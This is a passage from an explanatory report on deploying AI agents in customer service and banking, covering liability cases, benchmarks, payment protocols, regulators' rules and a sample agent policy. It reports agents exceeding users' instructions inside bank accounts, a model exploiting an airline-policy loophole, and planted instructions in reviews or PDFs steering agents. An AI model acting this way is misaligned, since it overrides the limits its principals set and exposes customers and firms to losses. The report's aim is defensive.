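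Data can also leak from one conversation to the next. Some agents keep notes, and a note about Priya's unpaid bill could appear in a reply to her competitor. Each conversation should start a fresh session, and the software should file each note under a single customer's number. The wholesaler can test this easily by creating two fake customers and trying to get each one's orders while logged in as the other.

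Promises need similar treatment. The agent should fetch prices, stock and delivery dates from the company's records, and a special price should count as an offer only when the order system has issued a numbered quote. Ordinary software can calculate a refund from the order and send it only to the card used for the purchase. The wholesaler might let the agent refund up to £50 without a clerk, with a cap of £500 a day across all customers. The shared cap limits losses if a customer finds a trick that works and posts it online.

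Some customers need help from a person. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined banks' chatbots, which mostly answered questions and took few actions. Its director at the time, Rohit Chopra, said customers complained of "getting stuck in circular arguments with a robot or getting wrong information", as Sweet reported. Older customers and those whose first language was not English could be left unable to reach a person. Chopra also warned that deploying a chatbot badly could break the law, according to Global Relay's *CFPB issues new spotlight on AI chatbots in banking*.

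A button that always reaches a clerk is safer than a model that decides when a customer is upset enough to need one. The software should also hand over any formal complaint or disputed charge, along with the conversation so far. If the shop's agent has 300 conversations a day and passes 10% of them to clerks, who spend six minutes on each, that adds up to three hours of clerks' time a day. A manager whose target is the share of conversations closed without staff will be tempted to hide the button.

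### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An early case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot involved Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but did not receive the reduction.

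Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024, saying it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the information accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

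The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, so the case leaves open whether a company must honour an absurd bargain that a customer talked its agent into. But the tribunal's reasoning would make it harder for a company to rely on a disclaimer such as "answers may be inaccurate".

The Hamburg Regional Court in Germany reached a comparable result in a defamation dispute in September 2025. It issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement that the company's chatbot, Grok, had posted about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The case was not about customer service, but it suggests that a company may have difficulty avoiding liability by blaming its software.

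### Following the policy every time

An agent that can change bookings may break the company's policy through its actions, as well as give wrong answers about fares. In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, built τ-bench to test whether agents follow policy when they act. The agent receives a shop's or an airline's written policy and tools for changing the company's records. Another language model plays the customer, who may ask for things the policy forbids. At the end, a program compares the records with the correct result, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if it was polite.

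The test also measures consistency with a score called pass^*k*, the chance that the agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would complete only about 2% in all eight (0.61^8), so it evidently handled some tasks reliably and failed repeatedly at others.

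Models have improved greatly since then. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 92% of the retail tasks in a successor test, τ²-bench. Given that average, the share of tasks it would complete in all eight of eight attempts must lie between 51% (0.92^8, if every task is equally hard) and 92% (if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest). The second case would be easier for the wholesaler to manage, because staff could find the kinds of request the agent gets wrong and route them to a clerk.

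A high score also depends on the policy being right. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described an airline task from the same test in which the policy barred changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket. The model found that the policy did allow an upgrade to a better cabin, after which the customer could change the flights. The test marked this as a failure. The customer would be pleased with the service, but the airline might consider it a loophole, and an agent that finds one can offer it to every customer who asks. A company that cares about the outcome should enforce the rule in the booking system as well as state it in the policy.

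### Why US banks shut agents out

An outside agent is one that a customer or third party runs on the organisation's systems. The organisation did not choose its model, write its prompt or set its permissions. In October 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, described such agents operating inside customers' accounts at American banks. In most cases the customers had handed over their own logins, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had also phoned call centres or seemed to exceed their users' instructions.

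Beliūnas (2026) writes in a newsletter article, *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, that the restrictions began about a week before that report, and adds the broker Charles Schwab to the list. The other details below come mainly from Mills and from *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

| Institution | Restriction |
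|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents until its own tools to protect customers are ready |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments |
| Citi | Forbids agents to log in or make transactions, but lets certain companies read account data with the customer's consent |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents, according to Mills' sources |
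| Wells Fargo | Restricts agents, and its terms reserve the right to block AI tools |
| Charles Schwab | Restricts outside agents, according to Beliūnas |

The restrictions are better documented than the incidents behind them. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Reuters could not confirm the Axios account and that Axios did not say which banks knew of unauthorised access. One executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had "gone rogue". A bank with that difficulty can't be sure that the agents it noticed were acting against anyone's instructions.

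### Safety and deposits

The banks have good reasons to object to shared passwords, even without a confirmed rogue agent. As with Dana's login at the wholesaler, the agent can do whatever the password's owner can, and the bank can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's software. The bank also can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this gap for shopping agents, where a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

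Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace what an agent moved. JPMorgan cited the risk of thousands of rogue agents.

But the banks also have money at stake. As Albu reports, lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and an economist at the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $5,000 to spare would earn $165 a year at 3.3% instead of $5. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half of the three banks' combined earnings.

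The customer's gain is therefore largely the bank's loss, and a rule that keeps agents out protects the bank's cheap funding as well as the customer's password. The economist had a wider concern, because banks use those deposits to make loans. That may justify regulators watching how fast deposits move, but it is a poor reason to stop a customer from choosing a better account.

The banks' conduct suggests that they expect the blocks to be temporary. Colliander (a Swedish business journalist) notes in *Bankerna* (2026) that several large banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Beliūnas reports that they are also negotiating to sell access to outside agents, and that some are helping to design an official route for Meta's agents. Banning shared passwords is justified now, but banning every outside agent that can make a payment is harder to defend once a safer route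 exists. A bank with a commercial interest in delay should not be the only one to decide when such a route exists.

The wholesaler has less reason to keep agents out of its web shop. An agent buying chairs is a customer, and the worst it can do with a guest account is place a bad order. The wholesaler could let agents browse and order freely but require a person to log in before anyone changes a saved address or card.

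### Access without the password

Open banking, in which a bank shares a customer's account data with another company at the customer's request, already offers a model for delegated access. Budgeting apps such as Quicken use it. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and sees what access the agent's provider is requesting. If the customer agrees, the bank gives the provider a token with narrow permissions, like those for internal agents. The customer can cancel the token without changing their password.

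Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* sets out what account information the bank will share with an outside company, what the company may use it for and how the customer can end the arrangement. A similar arrangement for payments might let an agent pay existing payees up to $200 a day until the end of March. The bank would know that an agent had sent each request and could refuse any payment that took the day's total over $200.

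For this to work, banks have to build the connections and agree on formats, and agent providers have to register and meet security rules. An agent with a password can start today. British law already requires banks to let authorised firms start payments for customers who consent, but it is up to the Financial Conduct Authority to decide which agents need authorisation (see the next section).

A token shows that a customer let an agent make payments, but not that the customer wanted this particular one. Signed payment instructions are meant to show that. The customer's phone uses a secret key to produce a code from the exact text of an instruction, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches the text. If somebody changes £360 to £3,600 after signing, the check fails.

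### Six chairs under Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, a shared format for such instructions, in September 2025. It calls a signed instruction a mandate. In the version published then, Priya's agent could buy six waiting-room chairs from the wholesaler like this:

1. Priya asks for six stackable chairs for no more than £400, delivered by Friday. The agent turns this into an intent mandate, which records what it may buy, the price limit and when the permission expires. Because Priya will be with patients when the agent buys, she signs the mandate on her phone.
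2. The agent contacts the wholesaler's sales software, which offers six chairs for £360. The wholesaler signs the offer and is then committed to those goods at that price.
3. The agent accepts, since the offer fits the intent mandate. This creates a cart mandate, which lists the exact goods and price. If Priya had been available, she would have seen the basket and signed the cart mandate herself. The wholesaler can also insist that she confirm it.
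4. A payment mandate tells the card network and Priya's bank that an agent is involved and that Priya was absent. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask her to confirm.
5. The wholesaler takes the £360 and sends the chairs. If Priya later disputes the charge, both sides can produce the signed records.

The records would make some disputes quick to settle. If the agent had spent £450, the intent mandate would show that this was over the limit. If the wholesaler had sent four chairs, its signed offer would show that it had offered six.

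They can't prove that the agent chose well. A planted instruction in a product review might steer it to flimsy chairs at £390, and every signature would still be valid because the purchase was within the limits. They also can't prove that Priya meant what she signed. She may have assumed that waiting-room chairs have padding, or tapped "confirm" without reading, as people do with other approval requests. A narrower mandate is better evidence of her wishes but leaves the agent less room to be useful, and a mandate as specific as "this model of chair, at £60 or less" hardly needs an agent.

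A signature also proves only that somebody used the key, and that could have been anyone holding the phone. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, wants agents to be able to show that a verified person authorised them to do specific things. Shikiar thinks banks are right to limit agents until they can show such credentials, according to *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026). The identity systems this requires are patchy. European Union states are supposed to issue digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, with banks accepting them by 2027, but the European Commission doubts that every state will be on time. In the US, only some states have digital driving licences.

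### When the agent pays the wrong person

Suppose Leo, an American, gives an agent his bank password and asks it to pay $900 in rent. The agent pays a stranger whose name is similar to his landlord's, and the stranger spends the money.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose to many kinds of unauthorised payment, and the bank usually bears the rest. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, warns banks that they may have to cover agents' mistakes under the Act and Regulation E, which implements it. But the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) points to an exception. If a customer gives a card or login to another person, who then makes a payment the customer did not intend, the customer may be liable. On that reading, Leo loses the $900. The association represents banks, which benefit from this reading, but it presents the exception as a gap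 in consumer protection.

The banks have since written the same result into their terms. Under Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, an agent's instructions count as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. In its own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank says only that it "may" treat such requests as the customer's. Citi's new terms make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, and PNC and Citizens have changed their terms too, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

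Terms alone can't settle the question, because the 1978 Act bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. A court may have to decide whether software counts as a "person" to whom Leo gave his password. The hacking clause looks more vulnerable, since Leo never gave his password to the thief. Lawyers already expect agents to test the limits of consumer law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

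A reasonable argument for making Leo pay is that he broke the bank's rules by sharing his password, and that refunding every such loss would encourage other customers to share theirs. But Leo is the least able to prevent the error. The agent's developer could make the agent check payees, and the bank could delay a first payment to a new one. The case for charging the customer is much weaker if an agent uses an official route and exceeds a signed limit, because the bank could have compared the payment with the limit before sending it.

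A customer's protection also depends on how the agent pays. The big card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders will not pay for unauthorised transactions, and they let customers dispute charges, all funded by merchants' fees. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use newer payment systems that lack these protections, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency). Customers can keep the protections by telling the agent which card to use. Businesses have less protection, because the 1978 Act covers only consumers' accounts, while Wells Fargo's new terms also apply to business banking, according to Faisal. A company that gives an agent its bank login should expect to bear any resulting loss.

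Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions on access, according to Albu, but the liability terms have drawn scrutiny. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' policies were unfair. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. The state's new consumer protection agency launched in July and is led by Chopra, the former CFPB director. Chopra announced in August that the agency would investigate how businesses use AI, according to Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI and chatbot* (2026).

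## What do financial regulators expect?

No financial regulator inspects the wholesaler's invoice agent, but the wholesaler's bank may well use a similar agent to pay its own suppliers. Supervisors can ask the bank about that agent's permissions, approvals and logs. A regulator can punish a bank for breaking a binding rule, whereas guidance only describes what the regulator considers sensible, and how much it matters in practice varies by country.

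### United States: guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A formula that predicts whether a borrower will repay is a model, but a sum in a spreadsheet is not.

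Much of the guidance would suit an agent. It recommends that banks normally validate a model before first using it, and monitor it afterwards. It also recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise the model and have enough standing to force changes. Banks should check a vendor's model too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says banks should use their own risk management practices to decide the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, said in May that she expected those practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

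The guidance can cover only part of a process. Suppose a bank's agent collects a small firm's accounts, enters figures into an old credit-scoring formula and rejects the application if the score is low. The guidance covers the formula but not the agent that chose the figures. An examiner might still ask about the agent, because the guidance warns that even a sound model is risky if someone misapplies it.

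This guidance is not binding, and the agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound" practices that result from poor management of model risk. Binding rules also apply whatever technology a bank uses. For example, a 2021 rule requires banks to notify their regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred.

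The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC took a further step on its own in November.

### The OCC's questions for examiners

The OCC's November framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, the kinds that the April guidance leaves out. It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. The questions in the last column are examples of what an examiner might ask about a bank's invoice agent.

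| Pillar | Components | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which records may the agent change? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What could a week of wrong payments cost? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops a supplier's PDF from redirecting a payment? |
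| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the agent, and what reports do they see? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How would the bank pay suppliers if the agent stopped? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Who, apart from the people who built it, has tested the controls? |

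According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may record who or what can start an agent, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. Resilience plans may also cover outside agents that use the bank's channels, such as the customers' agents that several large banks have blocked.

The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners sets no new requirements for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, a bank should manage the risk of an agent paying the wrong supplier along with its other operational risks.

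A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework. Examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They now have a common set of questions. A bank that can't say what its agent is allowed to do hasn't violated the framework, but its examiner will probably look harder for an unsafe practice.

State regulators have taken a similar approach. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many small banks will encounter the state version first.

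The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that comes from an executive order of autumn 2026 and that NIST now uses too. The OCC's definition covers the technologies in the old legal definition of AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". AI researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than any person, but the OCC also applies it to an agent that matches invoices. A compliance officer who searches only for "artificial intelligence" could miss the framework.

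### United Kingdom: old duties, named managers

The UK has no separate rules for agents either, but binding general duties apply to them. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm allocates responsibilities to named individuals, who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm.

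The FCA explained how these duties apply in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds an agent or buys one. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should be able to show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

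Firms should also prepare for customers' agents. They need to be able to tell whether they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA leaves each firm to consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so.

The statement's strongest warning is for technology companies. Parliament decides which activities need the FCA's authorisation, and a company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice.

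A new function can also bring a product under regulation. Suppose a start-up sells an app that explains savings rates, and later lets its agent move the user's money to the best account. The first version might need no authorisation, but the second might be a payment service. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that companies may have to repeat the assessment as they add functions. The FCA says it will intervene if a company provides regulated services without authorisation.

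The FCA has also published *AI in financial services* (2026), a review of good practice and areas for improvement. It draws on supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's testing programmes, in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support. In late November the FCA said agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes two options: approving each transaction, or letting the agent act within limits fixed in advance. A clear limit would be "move up to £500 a month between my own two accounts" rather than "look after my savings".

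After working with about 140 firms in 2025, the FCA reported that they found it hard to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). A firm is still responsible when it uses a supplier, so a bank that can't get answers from a supplier has to limit what the supplier's agent can do or choose another supplier.

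### Where the British duties start to strain

*The Mills Review*, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA, examined how well these duties work as people hand over more of their decisions to AI. It describes five roles for the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors an agent that acts within agreed limits.

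The review found that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles, becomes more complex for an approver and comes under pressure for an observer. Responsibility stays formally clear, but a manager may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control.

If the bank's invoice agent followed the wholesaler's approval tiers, it would be in both of the last two categories, because people approve large debts but nobody approves an ordinary matched invoice before the agent posts it. If the agent posted 300 wrong invoices, the responsible manager couldn't point to a person who had checked them, and would have to rely on records of the limits, the tests, the samples that clerks re-checked and the last rehearsal of the stop control. Those records are probably the best evidence of reasonable steps, though the FCA hasn't yet said how much evidence would be enough.

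### European Union: a binding law that predates agents

The EU has more binding law on this subject than the US or the UK. The most important for an invoice agent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers most kinds of financial firm and has applied since 17 January 2025. The EU adopted it in 2022, before agents were common, but its duties cover a firm's information technology in general.

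DORA turns several of the controls in earlier sections into legal duties. A firm must restrict system access to what legitimate and approved functions require, which is close to least privilege. It must record, test and approve changes to its systems. When it restores backup data using its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original. A bank that stored its backups as PocketOS did would struggle to meet that duty.

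A firm must also report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report about a month later. If an agent sent thousands of wrong payments overnight, staff would have to start the first report while they were still working out what it had done, so a searchable log would save time.

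Firms remain fully responsible for the technology they buy. They must keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. European authorities also directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, which include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist developer of language models.

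The AI Act has less to do with an invoice agent, because its heaviest duties apply to uses it calls high-risk. In finance these are mainly assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting the risk and price of their life or health insurance. The dates have also moved:

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
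| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. Once those duties apply, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers will have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act also requires developers to design such systems so that overseers can stop them and stay aware of automation bias. Given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, it will be difficult to keep overseers aware of that bias with an on-screen warning.

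Today, DORA covers the security and supplier of a bank's customer-service agent, and the AI Act requires the agent to be recognisable as an AI. If the agent also decided who gets a loan, the bank would face the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027.

### Singapore: detailed advice

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an early framework specifically for agents. It is voluntary. Because it applies to all industries, it is the only one of these documents that directly covers a company like the wholesaler.

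The agency advises organisations to assess an agent's risks and limit its powers before they deploy it, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and help users understand what it can do. They should require a person's approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and check that the approvals still work in practice. This advice is similar to the wholesaler's tiers.

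In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial firms. They explicitly covered agents, unlike the American guidance of April 2026. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Firms would get 12 months to adjust after the final version.

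The Monetary Authority of Singapore can consider a firm's failure to follow its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, even though the guidelines are not law. In April, the US agencies promised not to do this with their own guidance. A bank in Singapore is therefore under more pressure to follow guidance than one in New York, even where the advice is similar.

### How the four compare

In this table, "law" includes regulators' binding rules, and "guidance" includes proposals and voluntary frameworks.

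| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | Bank may name an executive and an owner for each use (guidance) | Named managers must take reasonable steps (law) | Board-level body is ultimately responsible for technology risk (law) | Board and senior managers oversee AI risk (guidance) |
| **Human oversight** | Approval or monitoring, depending on the consequences (guidance) | Firm shows that it understands the agent's autonomy (guidance) | Trained overseers for high-risk uses from December 2027 (law) | Approval at significant points (guidance) |
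| **Third parties** | Bank reviews vendors as part of assurance (guidance) | Firm answers for bought-in AI (law) | Contract register, exit plans, oversight of critical suppliers (law) | Firm assesses risks from suppliers' AI (guidance) |
| **Resilience** | Incident notice within 36 hours (law); tested suspension and recovery (guidance) | Firm sets a maximum tolerable disruption for important services (law) | Continuity tests, separate systems for restoring backups, incident report within 24 hours (law) | Testing before release and monitoring afterwards (guidance) |
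| **Evidence** | Inventory, documentation and independent audit (guidance) | Firm monitors customers' outcomes (law) | Incident reports now; logs of high-risk uses from December 2027 (law) | Inventory and risk ratings (guidance) |

The rules in the four places differ less in content than in legal force. A bank that works in all four could use DORA as its base for access, backups and suppliers, then add a named manager under the British rules and follow Singapore's advice on approvals. For a small American bank, this would cost more than doing what its own regulators ask, particularly because of the contract register and the yearly tests. A purely domestic bank might reasonably adopt only the parts that protect it from large losses.

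### Do agents need rules of their own?

Several people with experience of supervision think the existing rules are enough, at least for now. Mills concluded that the UK's framework "remains sound", and none of the firms in the review asked for a different model of accountability. Jessica Rusu of the FCA had already told Reuters in 2025 that the regulator would use the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty. In the US, Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools they can use now.

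In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Chris Stanley takes a similar view of the April footnote. Stanley thinks that the agencies left agents out because the technology was moving too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply.

Others think this leaves too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly but warns that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, but the bank now has to guess what a good answer would be. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

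Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. A new rule for agents would achieve little if examiners couldn't press a bank to follow it.

In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on senior managers' responsibility for AI. It also wanted stress tests that simulate an AI-related shock. The FCA's November statement meets part of the request for guidance, though "reasonable steps" remains vague. Members of TheCityUK, a lobby group for financial services, have also asked for "targeted clarity" on how existing duties apply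 to particular uses of AI.

There is a fairly strong case for relying on existing duties when an agent works inside one bank. A bank must already control who can move money, and a detailed rule could easily be a bad one. A rule requiring a person to approve every action by an agent, for example, would have left banks with thousands of unread requests and a false sense of safety. The main drawback of general duties is uncertainty, which worked examples could reduce without a new law.

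The case is weaker where no single bank can control the risk. If twenty banks use the same language model and a faulty update makes it misread invoices, all twenty may stop paying suppliers on the same morning, even if each took reasonable steps. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that regulators are increasing efforts to contain AI risks. The UK Treasury can already place critical suppliers under direct oversight, and British and EU authorities have agreed to coordinate supervision of such companies, according to the FCA. These powers help only if governments designate the suppliers that matter.

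Mills has more reservations about the existing rules than "remains sound" suggests. The review found that general-purpose chatbots can influence people's financial decisions without doing anything that needs authorisation, and it recommended that the FCA examine that gap within three to six months. It also suggested asking the government for wider powers and creating a trusted framework for how agents prove their identity and authority. The FCA's board must decide which recommendations to adopt. The regulator also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with banks and technology companies, but had set no date when it announced the plan in November.

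## What should the written policy say, and when must it change?

Regulators mostly leave companies to write their own rules for agents. A written policy records which controls the company chose, who is responsible for them and when someone must review them, though it can't itself stop a tool call. If the wholesaler had no policy, a new administrator could raise its £5,000 limit without knowing why the company chose it.

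### Clauses that someone can check

A clause is enforceable if software can block a breach or an auditor can tell from the records whether anyone broke it. The clauses on the left fail both tests.

| Weak clause | Enforceable replacement |
|---|---|
| Agents must be supervised. | The accounts payable manager owns the invoice agent. It may post matched invoices and add debts of up to £5,000 each to the payment batch, to a total of £60,000 a day. The log server records every tool call. Any clerk may stop the agent. |
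| Agents should have only the access they need. | The agent uses its own account, with the permissions in the attached table. Each quarter, IT tries every forbidden action with the agent's credential and records that it failed. |
| Staff must review important decisions. | The accounting system holds any debt above £5,000 until the finance manager has seen the invoice, order and delivery record and approved it. |
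| Staff may use only approved AI tools. | IT gives no credential to an agent that is not in the register. It answers requests to register one within two working days. |
| Staff must report problems promptly. | Anyone who suspects a fault stops the agent first, then tells its owner within an hour. The company disciplines nobody for a needless stop. |
| The company will review its agents regularly. | Approval lapses after 12 months, or as soon as one of the listed events occurs. |

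Wording with specific numbers goes out of date sooner than the vague wording it replaces, so the numbers should go in an attachment that the owner can revise without rewriting the policy.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, recommends that policies define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. The wholesaler could settle in advance, for example, whether a payment to the wrong supplier comes out of the finance department's budget or IT's, so that the manager who will bear the loss has a reason to read the log.

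### A register of agents

The policy can cover only the agents the company knows about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that is not on it.

The NCCoE concept paper leaves open which details a company should record about each agent. EFR recommends listing every component, with its version and known vulnerabilities, and whether a person approves the agent's actions, watches them or does neither. For the wholesaler, a useful entry would also include the agent's owner, its account, the systems it can change, the date of its last approval and how to stop it.

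Agents that staff have adopted on their own are harder to find. Suppose a salesperson has connected an agent to the company mailbox to draft quotes. IT can compare the register with three other lists: the keys it has issued, the outside apps that staff have allowed into their mailboxes, and expense claims for AI subscriptions. None of these lists will show an agent that runs in the salesperson's own browser under their login. The company has to ask staff about those agents, and it will get more honest answers if it offers a month in which they can declare them without penalty.

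IT should cancel the credentials of any undeclared agent it finds, then ask what the agent was for. If the agent saves a salesperson five hours a week, for example, the company may want to register it with narrower access.

Agents can also arrive in software the company already owns. An accounting vendor might add one in an ordinary update to a product bought years earlier. EFR advises assessing suppliers even where the contract does not mention agents.

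### The invoice agent's policy on one page

The wholesaler's complete policy could read as follows. The attachments are the permission table and the list of review events.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent processes supplier invoices. Any other use needs a new approval. |
| People | The accounts payable manager owns the agent and answers for its work. IT configures it. The finance manager releases payments and cannot change the agent's settings. |
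| Access | The agent uses its own account and only the permissions in the attached table. Nobody may lend it a login. |
| Allowed without approval | Draft invoices, post matched ones, send standard queries, and add debts of up to £5,000 each to the payment batch. |
| Daily limit | The agent may add £60,000 a day to the batch. The software holds anything more until the finance manager raises the limit for that day. |
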